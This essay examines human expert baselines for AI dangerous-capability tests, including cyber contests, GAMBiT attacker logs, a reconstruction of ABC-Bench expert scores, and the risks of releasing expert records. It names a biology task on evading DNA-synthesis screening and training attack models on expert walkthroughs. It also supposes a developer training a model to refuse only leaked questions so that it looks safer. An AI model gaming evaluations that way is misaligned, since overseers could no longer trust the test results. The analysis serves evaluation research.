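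Even with a public scoreboard, the comparison depends on who counts as a competitor. The best AI team in the first contest finished 20th, which was in the top 5% of registered teams but only the top 13% of teams that solved at least one challenge. At Cyber Apocalypse, the best agent came 859th, around the top 10% of registered teams and the top 21% of those that solved at least one challenge. Petrov and Volkov report both percentages, and anyone can check them against the scoreboards.

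The first contest's scoreboard is a fair record of that contest, but the choice of challenges also makes it a poor guide to how AI compares with human hackers in general. The organisers picked cryptography and reverse-engineering problems that agents could solve without connecting to other machines, and set the difficulty so that Palisade's existing agent would solve about half. The agents did much worse at Cyber Apocalypse, where about two-thirds of the challenges required such connections and the best agent solved 20 of 62.

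Contest times also need careful interpretation. Petrov and Volkov measure time as the contest platform Hack The Box does, from when a participant first opens a challenge to when the participant submits the flag. That period can include sleep, meals and work on other challenges. The times are also for teams, which averaged just over two players at Cyber Apocalypse. First-solve times have a different bias, because they show how fast the best team was. Peters suggests this bias could explain much of why his cyber horizons were about a tenth as long as METR's software horizons.

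A scoreboard also doesn't list anyone's qualifications, so Petrov and Volkov use a team's rank as a stand-in for expertise. They show that the horizon changes with the cut-off but stays at roughly the same order of magnitude. Their headline figure is one hour of effort for a "median CTF participant", but the chart's caption refers to the top 1% of human teams. They could show results for several definitions of an expert because they had data for all the competing teams. An organisation that recruits ten professionals has to choose a definition before it starts.

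Researchers can also plan a contest as a study from the start. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a 24-hour contest that researchers ran on a university campus. Each participant gave informed consent and completed surveys before and after the event. Ordinary contestants agree to appear on a scoreboard, but not to serve as a baseline for AI. The researchers ran AI agents on the same challenges at the same time, and the challenges were new, so neither the participants nor the agents could have seen them before.

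### Keystrokes from the GAMBiT experiments

The most detailed human records come from GAMBiT, a project that studied how habits of thought, such as reluctance to abandon a failing plan, affect people who break into computer networks. It was not designed to set a baseline for AI. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments with 19 or 20 skilled attackers each. Every participant spent two eight-hour days attacking a private copy of a simulated company network with about 40 machines.

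The release has a folder for each participant, labelled P01, P02 and so on. Each folder contains the person's keystrokes, copied text, typed commands and working notes, along with regular reports on what they were trying to do. It also contains background and demographic information and the person's answers to personality and reasoning tests. A separate spreadsheet combines the screening, demographic and test results for all participants. The three archives total more than 5 terabytes.

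Anyone using these records as a human baseline should probably start with the second experiment, because it had no traps. In the first and third, the researchers planted misleading files and accounts to provoke errors of judgement, so an AI model on a network without them would have an easier job than the people did. The second experiment's goals were still open-ended, such as finding valuable machines and stealing sensitive files, so an evaluator would first have to decide what counts as success and work out from the logs when each person achieved it.

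Beltz and colleagues list all three datasets on IEEE DataPort, a repository for research data, but the full recordings of network traffic are available there only for the first experiment. Researchers must ask for the others. In their ethics statement, Beltz and colleagues describe the data as "curated for research access via controlled repositories" and tell users to follow the repository's terms and any requirements from their own ethics boards.

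Beltz and colleagues say the notes and survey responses come from consenting participants. They don't reproduce the consent form or say whether participants agreed to particular later uses, such as training an AI model to predict an attacker's next command, which is close to one of the uses they suggest. The only step they describe to protect participants' identities is using numbers instead of names. They removed repeated keystrokes and details about running the simulation from the keystroke logs, but they don't mention searching for names, passwords or personal remarks that a participant might have typed during 16 hours of work.

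## What can raw data show that a summary hides?

A summary can report that a model beat the median expert without giving that expert's score. ABC-Bench, a three-task benchmark for biology agents, reports more about its experts' scores than most benchmarks do. For one task, the published tables are detailed enough to estimate each expert's score. The median expert seems to have scored about zero, and only the experts' submissions could explain why.

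### Rebuilding the scores on one task

The task in question, Fragment Design, is to design short pieces of DNA that a company could make and a laboratory could join into a longer sequence. The other two tasks are Screening Evasion, which adds the aim of getting past the company's safety checks, and Liquid Handling Robot, which involves writing code that makes a laboratory robot join the pieces. Scores run from 0 to 1, with partial credit.

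Liu and colleagues report 175 hours of expert work, with up to five hours and $200 for each task. The experts averaged 0.33 on Fragment Design (12 people), 0.22 on Screening Evasion (13 people) and 0.20 on Liquid Handling Robot (9 people). Their main finding about people is that every model outperformed the median expert on all three tasks.

A second table gives each model's percentile among the experts. With 12 experts, a model that outscores 7 of them is at the 58th percentile, and one that outscores 11 is at the 92nd. Four of the Fragment Design results are enough to rebuild the experts' scores:

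| Model's score | Published percentile | Experts who scored lower |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 58th | 7 of 12 |
| 0.75 | 58th | 7 of 12 |
| 0.76 | 92nd | 11 of 12 |
| 1.00 | 92nd | 11 of 12 |

A model that scores 0.75 outscores 7 of the 12 experts, and one that scores 0.76 outscores 11, so four experts must have scored about 0.75. A model with a perfect score still outscores only 11, so the twelfth expert must have scored 1.00. These five experts have about 4 points in total. An average of 0.33 across all 12 also gives a total of about 4 points, so the other seven share at most about 0.04 of a point, even with the most generous rounding.

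The published standard error, which measures how uncertain the average is, fits this pattern. It equals the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of people. Seven scores of 0, four of 0.75 and one of 1.00 have a standard deviation of 0.417, and dividing that by √12 gives 0.12, the published value.

This is an inference from rounded numbers, and Liu and colleagues do not publish the individual scores. If it is right, five experts did well, seven scored about zero, and none scored near the average of 0.33. The median of 12 scores is the midpoint between the sixth and seventh lowest, so it would also be about zero. A model could therefore have "outperformed the median expert" on this task with a score of 0.05.

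The models did much better than that. All eight scored at least 0.70, and five scored higher than 11 of the 12 experts. So the comparison with the median makes the models' results look less impressive than they were and hides how badly most of the experts did.

Researchers in medicine use similar methods to check published trials. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* describes the GRIM test, which checks whether a reported average is possible for a group of a given size, and SPRITE, which builds plausible datasets from summary statistics. Such methods work only when the published figures happen to be informative. If no model had scored 0.75 or 0.76, the four experts in the middle would have been much harder to place. A successful reconstruction can also expose individuals' results that a builder meant to keep private.

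The same method gives a less complete answer for Screening Evasion. The percentiles show that six of the 13 experts scored 0.39 or higher. Given the average, the other seven had a mean of about 0.04 at most, so the median expert scored between zero and just under 0.3. Four of the eight models have no published score on this task because they refused all or nearly all of the attempts. The claim that every model beat the median expert is therefore based on only four models here.

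### Biology, coding or effort?

An expert who scored zero on Fragment Design may, for example, have misunderstood the biology, made a mistake in the code, or not tried very hard. Liu and colleagues attribute the wide variation between experts to differences in motivation, knowledge of biology and coding ability, but do not estimate how much each contributed.

Coding is a plausible reason for the experts' poor results. They had to submit a Python script that would generate the DNA fragments, though Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a specialist would more naturally use a dedicated design tool or work by hand. A biologist could know how to divide the sequence and still submit a script that returned nothing useful. In its summary of the results, SecureBio says the experts were most consistently outpaced in coding.

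Effort may also have affected the scores. The $200 payment depended on "reasonable effort" but not on the score or the time spent. An expert who used all five hours earned $40 an hour, less than the $50 an hour that the novice uplift study paid beginners for coding tasks. The experts reported using most of their time. Liu and colleagues suspect the experts would have done better with feedback on their early work, because some would have spent more time checking their answers and less on background reading.

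The paper also gives examples of mistakes in biological reasoning, such as ruling out suitable overlaps between fragments too early. If most of the zeros came from such mistakes, ABC-Bench would be good evidence that models outperform experts at this kind of biology. If most came from faulty code, the result would mostly show that models program better than biologists do. If most came from experts giving up early, the baseline would be weak evidence about either skill.

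The submissions could probably settle much of this. The instructions asked the experts to add comments explaining their steps and reasoning, so a reviewer could compare what each person meant to do with what the script did. The screenshots that SecureBio used to check for AI use would help too. A reviewer could then tell someone who worked for four hours and made one mistake in a loop from someone who pasted in a template and left.

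A few corrections could change the main finding. The graders fixed simple syntax errors before scoring, but not errors in a script's logic. Suppose two of the seven failed scripts contained good biology and a small logical mistake, and would have scored 0.75 once repaired. The median would then rise from 0 to 0.75, above the scores of two of the models and level with a third, so the models would no longer all beat the median expert on this task.

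Giving code that doesn't work a zero, whoever wrote it, is fair if the aim is to measure who can finish the whole task alone, but less fair if the aim is to measure who understands the biology. With access to the scripts, a reader could score the experts both ways.

The scripts would also help show whether graders treated people and models alike. SecureBio found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sometimes made indentation errors when submitting a script for ABC-Bench. The graders had corrected this kind of error for the human experts, but SecureBio does not mention correcting it for the model.

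The experts and the models also worked from different instructions. The experts received an earlier version of each task, with more hints about the biology and the method, while the latest models received newer versions. The equipment and amounts of liquid in the robot task also differed slightly between versions, and Liu and colleagues graded the experts against the setup in the instructions the experts received. These differences may not matter much. The benchmark's software can still run the old version, so anyone with access could test this by giving the models the experts' instructions.

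How experts compare with novices depends on which summary figure a reader uses. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices averaged 0.167 on Fragment Design without AI and 0.778 with it. The experts' average of 0.33 was twice that of the unaided novices. But if the reconstruction is right, the unaided novices' average was higher than the experts' median. On Screening Evasion, novices scored zero with or without AI, while several experts scored 0.39 or more, so that task seems to separate experts from novices much better.

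### Figures that do not fit together

The tables for the robot task place two models at the 90th percentile among nine experts. This is puzzling, because a model that outscores eight of nine people is at the 89th percentile and one that outscores all nine is at the 100th. The 90th percentile would fit a group of ten.

The total of 175 hours is odd too, because the three groups add up to 34 scored attempts, which at a maximum of five hours each could take at most 170 hours. If ten people did the robot task, there would be 35 attempts, and 35 times five is exactly 175. SecureBio may have multiplied the number of attempts by the time limit instead of adding up the hours people worked, or the total may include the two incomplete submissions that Liu and colleagues left out of the analysis.

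Neither discrepancy much affects how the models compare with the experts. But from the summary alone, a reader can't tell whether a number was rounded incorrectly or a participant is missing. A reader could resolve both discrepancies in minutes with a table listing each attempt, its duration, its score and whether the analysis included it.

### Experts who answered two questions

The GPT-5.5 assessment shows why it matters how many questions each expert answered. SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions of the model for a week in April 2026 and reported that the later version exceeded all expert scores on its four question-and-answer tests. The model scored 53.2% on the 96 questions of World Class Biology, which SecureBio described as the 100th percentile of the experts who took the test.

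According to a chart caption in the same assessment, the model outperformed every expert except one, who had answered only two questions.

It would be unreasonable to treat this person as proof that some experts are still ahead. Suppose an expert has a 30% chance of getting any given question right. With two questions, the chance of a perfect score is 9%. With 20 questions, the chance of scoring above 53% is only about 2%. (World Class Biology uses a grading rubric, so real scores are less all-or-nothing than this.)

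Short question sets can also make experts look worse than they are. The same expert has a 49% chance of getting both questions wrong. SecureBio mentions the person with two questions because that person beat the model. If others answered only two or three questions and scored lower than the model, they would count among the experts it outperformed, and readers wouldn't know how few questions they had answered. Listing the number of questions each expert answered would solve the problem, as would setting a minimum in advance.

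SecureBio warns that experts often answer only a subset of the questions. Hanna, the invented molecular biologist, answered only 20 and got 7 right, or 35%. The model scored 50% on all 100 questions, so it appears to be ahead. But Hanna's 20 questions may have been unusually difficult. If the model got only 5 of them right, Hanna did better on the questions they both answered. Readers could see this from per-item scores for both of them, but not from the two totals.

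Models may also be scored on only some of the questions, because they refuse the others. Liu and colleagues exclude refused attempts from their scores. Claude Opus 4.6 has a perfect 1.00 on Fragment Design but refused 58% of the attempts, so its score would be about 0.42 if refusals counted as zero. On SecureBio's test of work with human pathogens, Claude Opus 4 outscored GPT-5.5 only on the questions it answered, and it refused more than 90% of the test's questions.

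Leaving out refusals gives a better idea of what the model knows, while counting them as zero is closer to what an ordinary user would get. With either method, readers can't see how the experts did on the questions that the model answered. If a model tends to refuse the most dangerous questions, and those are also the hardest, then leaving out refusals gives the model an easier test than the experts took.

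### Finding faulty questions

Some of an expert's answers that were marked wrong may be correct. A question can be ambiguous, the answer key can contain a mistake, or the grader can reject a correct answer because of its format. Readers can't detect these problems from an average score.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), a position paper, argues that evaluators should by default release the questions, the test conditions, each response and each score, whenever this is legally and ethically possible. To show that this can be done, the paper presents an archive of more than 10 million responses from 444 models. The same reasoning applies just as well to data from people.

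Two statistics calculated from raw data help identify faulty questions. A question's difficulty is the average score on it as a share of the maximum. Its discrimination is the correlation between people's scores on that question and their scores on the rest of the test. On a good question, people who do well overall usually score higher than people who do badly. If the strongest test-takers tend to get a question wrong while the weakest get it right, someone should check the answer key.

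Patterns across questions can also show that a test measures the wrong thing. The position paper examines 1,000 simple logic puzzles about which animals are afraid of which. The questions fell into three groups that closely matched the correct answers. In one group the answer was always "sheep", and in another almost always "wolf". A model could apparently do well on a whole group by favouring one animal, with little deduction.

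Such checks can change a ranking. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) used the pattern of right and wrong answers to pick out 50 suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks, which reviewers then inspected. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of those questions were flawed. The paper also reports that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place on a school mathematics test after other researchers removed the faulty questions. In one case, the automatic grader had accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00".

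Truong and colleagues recommend results from 60 to 80 models, and note that designers of human exams usually have thousands of test-takers or more. Dangerous-capability tests have far fewer people. If a dozen experts each answer a different set of questions, a question may have only two or three human scores, so a negative correlation could easily be due to chance. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) also lists sparse data among the features of AI benchmarks that cause problems for the usual statistics.

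When a group is too small for any statistical test, it makes more sense to read the answers. If three virologists independently choose the same statement that the answer key marks as wrong, the question is worth rechecking. This is particularly useful for VCT, where scoring is all-or-nothing and one mistake in the key can make every knowledgeable expert lose credit for the entire question.

The novice uplift study had an error that only detailed scores could fix. On a long virology task, the researchers accidentally left a required section out of the instructions for people. That section accounted for 3 of the 10 criteria for grading the models on the final part of the task. Because the researchers had a result for each criterion, they could rescore the people on the other seven.

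The study did not rescore the models, though it acknowledges that a strict comparison would require doing so. A person who met all seven remaining criteria would get full marks for that part, while a model that met the same seven and missed the other three would get 70%. Anyone with the models' results for each criterion could rescore them without rerunning the study.

### Putting different question sets on one scale

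Unequal question sets need not ruin a comparison. Exam designers have long used item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate how able each test-taker is and how hard each question is at the same time. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applies a common version to language models. With the terms written out, the chance of a correct answer is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

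Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance of success is 50%. The number a is the question's discrimination, which sets how quickly the chance of success rises with ability. METR's time-horizon formula is the same curve, with the logarithm of the task's length as the difficulty and the logarithm of the model's horizon as its ability.

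Suppose one expert gets 60% on easy questions with a difficulty of −1, and another gets 40% on hard questions with a difficulty of 1. If a is 1 throughout, the formula gives the first expert an ability of about −0.6 and the second about 0.6, so the second is stronger despite the lower percentage. An analyst could estimate the abilities of a model and a dozen experts in the same way, even if no two of them had answered the same questions.

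The hard part is estimating how difficult each question is. If only two or three experts answered each one, an analyst would probably have to estimate difficulty from the results of dozens of AI models. This assumes that the same questions are hard for models and for people, which may well be false. A question about a blurry photograph of a cell culture could be easy for a virologist and hard for a model, while a question about an obscure paper could be the reverse. Per-item human scores would at least let an analyst look for such differences, though with so few experts only large ones would be detectable.

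RAND, an American research institute, has used item response theory to study which biology tasks still provide useful information about AI models. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many no longer do, but that a smaller group still separates stronger models from weaker ones. The models' latest improvements were concentrated in difficult tasks that in theory matter for real-world risk.

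An average human baseline is less useful when recent models all get many of the questions right. Imagine a test of 100 questions, 70 of which every recent model answers correctly. A model could beat the experts by a wide margin overall because of those 70 questions, while the experts still led on the other 30. The model could also lead on both sets. These two cases have very different implications for safety, but the experts' average score is consistent with both. The test's builder could show which case holds by publishing the experts' average on the 30 hard questions, without releasing any questions or naming anyone.

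### Do outsiders find anything?

The case for releasing raw data depends on how often outsiders would find problems in it. The best evidence on this comes from medicine, where the journal *Anaesthesia* audited clinical trials submitted to it. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* reports that 73 of more than 500 trials (14%) contained false data. The editors had data on individual participants for 153 of the trials, and 44% of those contained false data, according to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*.

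The 153 trials with individual data accounted for about 67 of the 73 problem cases (44% of 153), and the 350 or so others accounted for only about six. Selection may explain part of the gap, if the editors were more likely to request data from trials that already looked suspicious. But the other trials probably also had problems that the editors couldn't find from summaries alone.

Comparing individual records, a method used to find fraud, could also find honest mistakes in human baselines for AI tests, such as a wrong answer key, a missing instruction or an expert who answered only two questions. An outside contributor has already done something similar with METR's task times. Such mistakes are likelier than fraud. Nothing suggests that anyone has fabricated a baseline, and people who build these tests have less to gain from fraud than a researcher whose drug trial failed.

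*Position* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025), a paper on human baselines for AI tests, argues that baselines need to be more rigorous and more transparent before people and models can be meaningfully compared. It provides a reporting checklist. Using a checklist takes little effort and makes builders state how many experts they used and what the experts were allowed to do, but it relies on the builders to notice any problems. The ABC-Bench paper gives the size of each group, the pay, the time limit, the exclusions and the instructions for two of the three tasks, but readers still have to do arithmetic to discover that the median expert probably scored zero.

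Contamination is one of two common objections to publishing results question by question. The position paper replies that openness also helps developers filter the questions out of their training data, and that evaluators can limit access to verified users or delay the release. For human baselines, a simpler answer is that a table of scores labelled by person and question number doesn't contain the questions.

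The other objection is the extra work. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* points out that evaluators have already generated the responses, so most of the remaining work is formatting and checking. Human data take more care, because someone has to remove personal details. But they are also harder to replace, because a new baseline requires recruiting experts who haven't seen the questions, while another lab can rerun a model overnight.

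### What the records cannot settle

Even complete records would not show whether a builder had chosen the right experts. Liu and colleagues say that there is no consensus on who counts as an expert, and that other groups would get different scores. Professional bioinformaticians might have done much better on the same tasks, and laboratory virologists might have done worse. Readers could use the CVs to confirm that the recruits met the stated requirements, but not to judge whether those requirements were sensible.

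The records also leave out people who never took part. If the best specialists ignored the offer, the baseline describes only the people who accepted it. A count of refusals would show how selective the process was, but not what the missing people would have scored.

Raw data also can't show how people would have performed under different conditions. A script can show that an expert made a coding mistake, but not what that person would have designed with their usual software, a colleague to consult and a month to work. Liu and colleagues recommend letting future baseliners use their normal tools, which would require a new study. Such a study might be more useful for judging the danger from a determined attacker than any amount of detail about the old one.

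Some records also depend on participants being accurate and honest. The ABC-Bench experts reported their own hours, and screenshots would not show a chatbot open on a second device. Releasing these records would let outsiders look for inconsistencies, such as a claim of five hours' work with screenshots covering only two, but the reported hours would still be estimates.

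## What harm could the released records do?

Released records could give an attacker a working method, show which steps are hardest, or help someone train a hacking tool. They could also spoil the test or draw attention to a weakness that few people had noticed. Most of this danger comes from the written answers and transcripts, and very little from the scores.

### The case for withholding everything

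Many harmful projects need several pieces of information. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, argue that the piece hardest to discover is usually the most hazardous. By that reasoning, the records of a dangerous-capability test are unusually sensitive. Anyone who obtained all the records would have a list of important steps, with correct solutions to some, without having to find or persuade an expert.

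Release is also permanent, because nobody can recall a file that people have downloaded. A builder that wrongly withholds a file can still publish it later. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* warns that it takes only one well-meaning scientist to make a dangerous technical detail permanently public. When the size of a hazard is uncertain, Lewis and colleagues recommend caution, because underestimating it does more harm than overestimating it.

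Legal risk is another reason to withhold the records. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers who publish a study of AI help with weapons development could inadvertently break national security laws or treaties such as the Biological Weapons Convention.

The case for withholding details is much weaker when they could not help an attacker. Ho and Berg (2025) found in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that model reports often leave out details that seem harmless. In one trial, Anthropic set a threshold at five times a baseline of 25%, which would be 125%, but did not report the maximum possible score. Publishing that maximum would not have helped an attacker.

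### Answers that work as instructions

How much someone could learn from a written answer depends on the type of test. On VCT, an answer is a set of ticks against numbered statements, and a reader can learn no virology from it without the question. On ABC-Bench, an answer is a program. No method has been published for the Screening Evasion task, and a good program for it would be a usable part of such a method.

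Experts' answers are more dangerous when released with the answer key or per-item scores, because anyone could then pick out the correct ones in seconds. A builder that releases both answers and scores with matching participant numbers makes this possible. Without the key or scores, a full set of virologists' answers to VCT would be a very poor guide, since they averaged about 22%. Failed attempts can still be useful, because they show which approaches to avoid.

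Test builders can reduce the hazard when they design the test. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) notes that the makers of WMDP, a public test of hazardous knowledge, filtered out the most sensitive information before releasing it. Others use harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria. This makes the answers safer, but not completely safe, because a stand-in is a good test only if the skill carries over to the dangerous task, so some of what a correct answer teaches may carry over too.

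The tests also differ in how closely they resemble real misuse. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) puts VCT in a group of private tests of "dual-use" skills (skills with both good and harmful uses). It puts the Human Pathogen Capability Test in a higher-risk group, for tests of work directly related to harmful agents or deliberate substitutes for them. Applying one rule to all expert answers in biology would ignore this difference.

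### Scores that mark the hard steps

A table might record that participant 4 got question 37 wrong. An attacker learns nothing from this if the questions are private. If the attacker also has the questions, the table shows which steps most specialists get wrong, which the attacker could use to decide where to hire help or look for another approach. Defenders would also benefit from knowing which barriers are effective.

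Topic labels pose an intermediate risk. "Question 37: 1 of 12 correct" is uninformative, but adding the name of a laboratory procedure could make it a useful hint. Test builders can avoid this by numbering the questions at random and leaving out the topics.

A score can also show that a task is possible. Bruce Schneier, a computer security specialist, argued during a dispute over flu research that knowing a result exists can give others much of what they need to reproduce it. In *Securing Medical Research*, he suspected that this was even truer of virology than of computing. If a task has no published solution, readers can infer from a score well above zero that someone found at least part of one. But they can already infer this from the average, so listing the individual scores adds almost nothing.

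### Transcripts as training data

The evidence that expert records could improve attack tools comes from penetration testing, in which people break into a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset*, argues that a shortage of records of experts at work, rather than the ability of the underlying models, holds AI back in this field. Alias Robotics, the company behind the dataset, collected 230,935 session logs in fourteen months from users of its free hacking software, and shares them only with partner organisations and selected customers.

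The claim needs some caution. It comes from a 2024 paper on a system called PentestGPT. Mayoral-Vilches co-wrote the paper, and Alias Robotics has a commercial interest in such records seeming scarce. Models have also improved a great deal since 2024. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest cyber tasks, so any shortage has evidently not stopped the leading developers from building models that can do such work, although they may have private records.

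Expert records could matter more to someone training a small model on their own computer, where no company monitors its use. Mayoral-Vilches describes an experiment of roughly this kind, called Pentest-R1. Its researchers took more than 500 expert walkthroughs, which are written accounts of how to solve hacking tasks, and split them into about 14,000 steps. Each step had a thought, a command and a result. They trained a small downloadable model on these steps in different ways and measured how many tasks it could solve on two hacking tests:

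| Training | AutoPenBench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 7.5% |
| Imitating the experts' steps | 3.0% | 7.5% |
| Reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the recorded steps | 9.1% | 12.5% |
| Both of these, then reinforcement learning on live tasks | 24.2% | 15.0% |

Imitation alone produced no gain. Mayoral-Vilches attributes 15 points of the final AutoPenBench score to imitation, because the score falls to 9.1% without it. But 9.1% is also the reported score for the model that never practised on live tasks, so some of the gain may have come from practice.

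Five hundred walkthroughs is about as many as a large baseline study would produce. METR has roughly 460 attempts at its HCAST tasks, though only some are in cybersecurity. A release of that size could plausibly help someone train a small attack model. The model in this experiment still failed 85% of the Cybench tasks. Training on the records of a single test may also teach a model the quirks of that test's software. Mayoral-Vilches cites a study of 16 environments in which models trained on such records did much worse after small changes to the interface.

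Baseline transcripts would also differ from the CAI logs, which record people directing AI agents. Half of the prompts those people wrote are 75 characters or shorter. A transcript from a baseliner working without AI contains every command the person typed, including mistakes and the steps taken to recover from them. Such transcripts might be better training material, but the CAI paper does not test this.

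In laboratory biology, this kind of training is harder because an experiment can take weeks, so a model cannot practise thousands of times overnight. The greater worry is what people could learn from the transcripts. Lewis and colleagues point out that scientific papers seldom convey practical laboratory know-how, and that this gap may be an important barrier to misuse. A recording of a specialist thinking aloud could supply some of that know-how.

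### Answers that spoil the test

Leaked answers can ruin a test even if they would be useless to an attacker. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, express how well a question separates leading models as:

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the question's difficulty and c is the ability of the leading models. The function φ is largest when θ equals c, because a question cannot distinguish between models if they all get it right or all get it wrong. The question's exposure, z, ranges from 0 if it is secret to 1 if it has fully leaked. At an exposure of 0.5, a question has lost half its value. Esposito and Zhang also assume that harder questions cost disproportionately more to replace, since fewer people can write them. The formula describes how leaks do damage but does not estimate how much a given release would do.

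Readers can sometimes work out a withheld question from its answer. For example, a program with comments explaining each step reveals most of what the task required.

A leak can distort scores on a test of dangerous skills in either direction. A model that has memorized the answers looks more dangerous than it is, and its developer may add unnecessary safeguards. A developer could also train a model to refuse only the leaked questions, which would make the model look safer than it is. After a known leak, a developer could dismiss a real warning as contamination.

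Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping live questions secret while being open about procedures, such as how the organisation selects experts, checks for contamination and retires old questions. For a human baseline, their advice would favour publishing the study protocol and a summary of the experts' credentials.

### Attention to a weakness

An attention hazard can give people an idea they would not otherwise have had. Lewis and colleagues cite a report that American concern about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons programme.

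Liu and colleagues acknowledge the risk in ABC-Bench's impact statement. They left out the Screening Evasion prompt, and they argue that the benchmark tests capabilities already documented in public literature and measures skills without giving new help. The claim about public literature fits Fragment Design and the robot task, but it is hard to reconcile with the paper's account of Screening Evasion.

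Omitting the prompt was still sensible, because publishing it would have given readers a request they could try on other models. The researchers had worded it to conceal the purpose of the task, and several models refused it anyway, but others did not. The experts' instructions for the same task may be even more sensitive, because they contained more hints about the biology.

For most tests, though, the attention comes from the headline result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* describes its own attention hazard as "barrier-lowering", and the finding behind that hazard was already in the published summary. A table with each expert's score would not have made the finding more noticeable.

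Secrecy can also attract attention. Lewis and colleagues warn that publicly arguing over whether to release something advertises it and reveals to attackers which approaches experts fear most. A builder would make the same mistake by announcing that it is withholding "the three most dangerous answers." It could instead state only that the written answers are not public. The standard by McCaslin and colleagues lets a developer use a third-party attestation for any detail it reasonably believes should stay private, even if the standard does not list that detail as sensitive.

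### The H5N1 papers

In 2011, biologists publicly argued over whether to publish a study's conclusions without its details. Two research groups had altered H5N1, a bird flu virus, so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. The groups submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review them.

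The board recommended publishing the conclusions but removing the details that would let others repeat the work. The government passed this recommendation to the journals in December, a step that CIDRAP News' *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011) called unprecedented. It was only a request, since the board had no legal authority over publication, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* explains.

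According to NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012), the editors would consider removing the details only if scientists who needed them had another way to get them. The government began work on a secure access system. In February 2012, after a meeting at the World Health Organization, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. When the board met again in March, the government still had no such system.

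The board also had new information by then, including a clarification that the altered virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. It voted unanimously to publish one revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the other. The Scientist reported in April that the US health secretary and the director of the National Institutes of Health agreed. Both papers then came out.

The board's members seem to have changed their minds for more than one reason. According to *One Study, Two Paths*, the consensus was that the research was less dangerous than it had first appeared. But board member Ken Berns also told the publication that "they found out they couldn't make redaction work", because no good international system existed for sharing the details and no agency would take on the job. The outcome is therefore poor evidence that full publication was safe, and better evidence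 that a plan to withhold details can fail if nobody has agreed in advance to hold and share them.

NSABB later listed four features that would favour restricting an H5N1 study:

- it produces a virus that could do substantial harm;
- the harm could come soon;
- defences are missing or inadequate;
- misuse would take little extra information and only readily available skills and materials.

Baseline records would rarely have the first feature, because test-takers mostly answer questions or write designs and do not make new viruses. An anonymous table of scores has none of the four features. A correct answer to a task such as Screening Evasion comes closer to having them, especially if current screening cannot detect the method, but a user would still need laboratory skills and materials.

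Withholding data can also hide a mistake about the danger. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralize, and kept its genetic sequence out of public databases. Lewis and colleagues recount that when other laboratories eventually received the strain, their tests contradicted the finding about antitoxins. Secrecy had limited how many groups could check it. An alarming comparison between models and experts could be wrong for a reason as ordinary as faulty code in the experts' answers.

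### What the records add once models beat the experts

The experts' answers may still be worth guarding even if a chatbot can already give better ones. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argues that the added risk of releasing knowledge depends on whether an attacker would have obtained it anyway and whether the attacker could use it. Strong models lower the added risk by making the knowledge easier to get elsewhere, but they can also raise it by explaining a specialist's notes to someone who could not otherwise have followed them.

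Even if a model outscores the experts, the experts' answers may still be unsafe to publish. Suppose that, without AI, 90% of would-be attackers lack a certain method, and 10% of those could use it if someone published it. Publication would then help 9% of all would-be attackers. Now suppose that, with AI, 30% lack the method, but 40% of those could use it if someone published it. Publication would then help 12%. These numbers are invented, and others would give the opposite result.

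A company can train its model to refuse dangerous requests and can block users who keep trying, but a downloaded file has no such safeguards. If a chatbot refused to help someone with Screening Evasion, that person could open an expert's solution instead.

This counter-argument is weaker when models with downloadable weights can do the task. Liu and colleagues tested two such models, and neither refused much. On Screening Evasion, both outscored most of the 13 experts, though judging by the published percentiles, one expert seems to have done at least as well as the better model. Most of the experts' submissions would therefore add little to what these models can already produce, and only one or two good ones remain a concern.

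Shevlane and Dafoe reject the related argument that publishing is harmless because someone else will soon publish the same thing. They suggest asking what decision one would want the whole field to make. One builder's release of a dozen programs might make little difference, but if every builder did the same, they would create a growing library of graded expert work on the steps that matter most.

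### Patches, laboratory techniques and retired tests

Unlike most laboratory methods, cyber records can become much less dangerous once the flaws they reveal are fixed. Shevlane and Dafoe explain that a software company can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the fix to users over the internet, but there may be no equivalent for a biological virus. At the time of their paper, scientists still had no HIV vaccine after decades of work.

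Publication has even made software safer. According to Schneier, companies used to ignore flaws that researchers reported privately, and began to fix them quickly only when researchers published full details. Researchers now commonly give a company a month or two to fix a flaw before they publish. If a baseliner finds a real flaw during a test, the builder can do the same and hold back the transcript until the company has released a fix.

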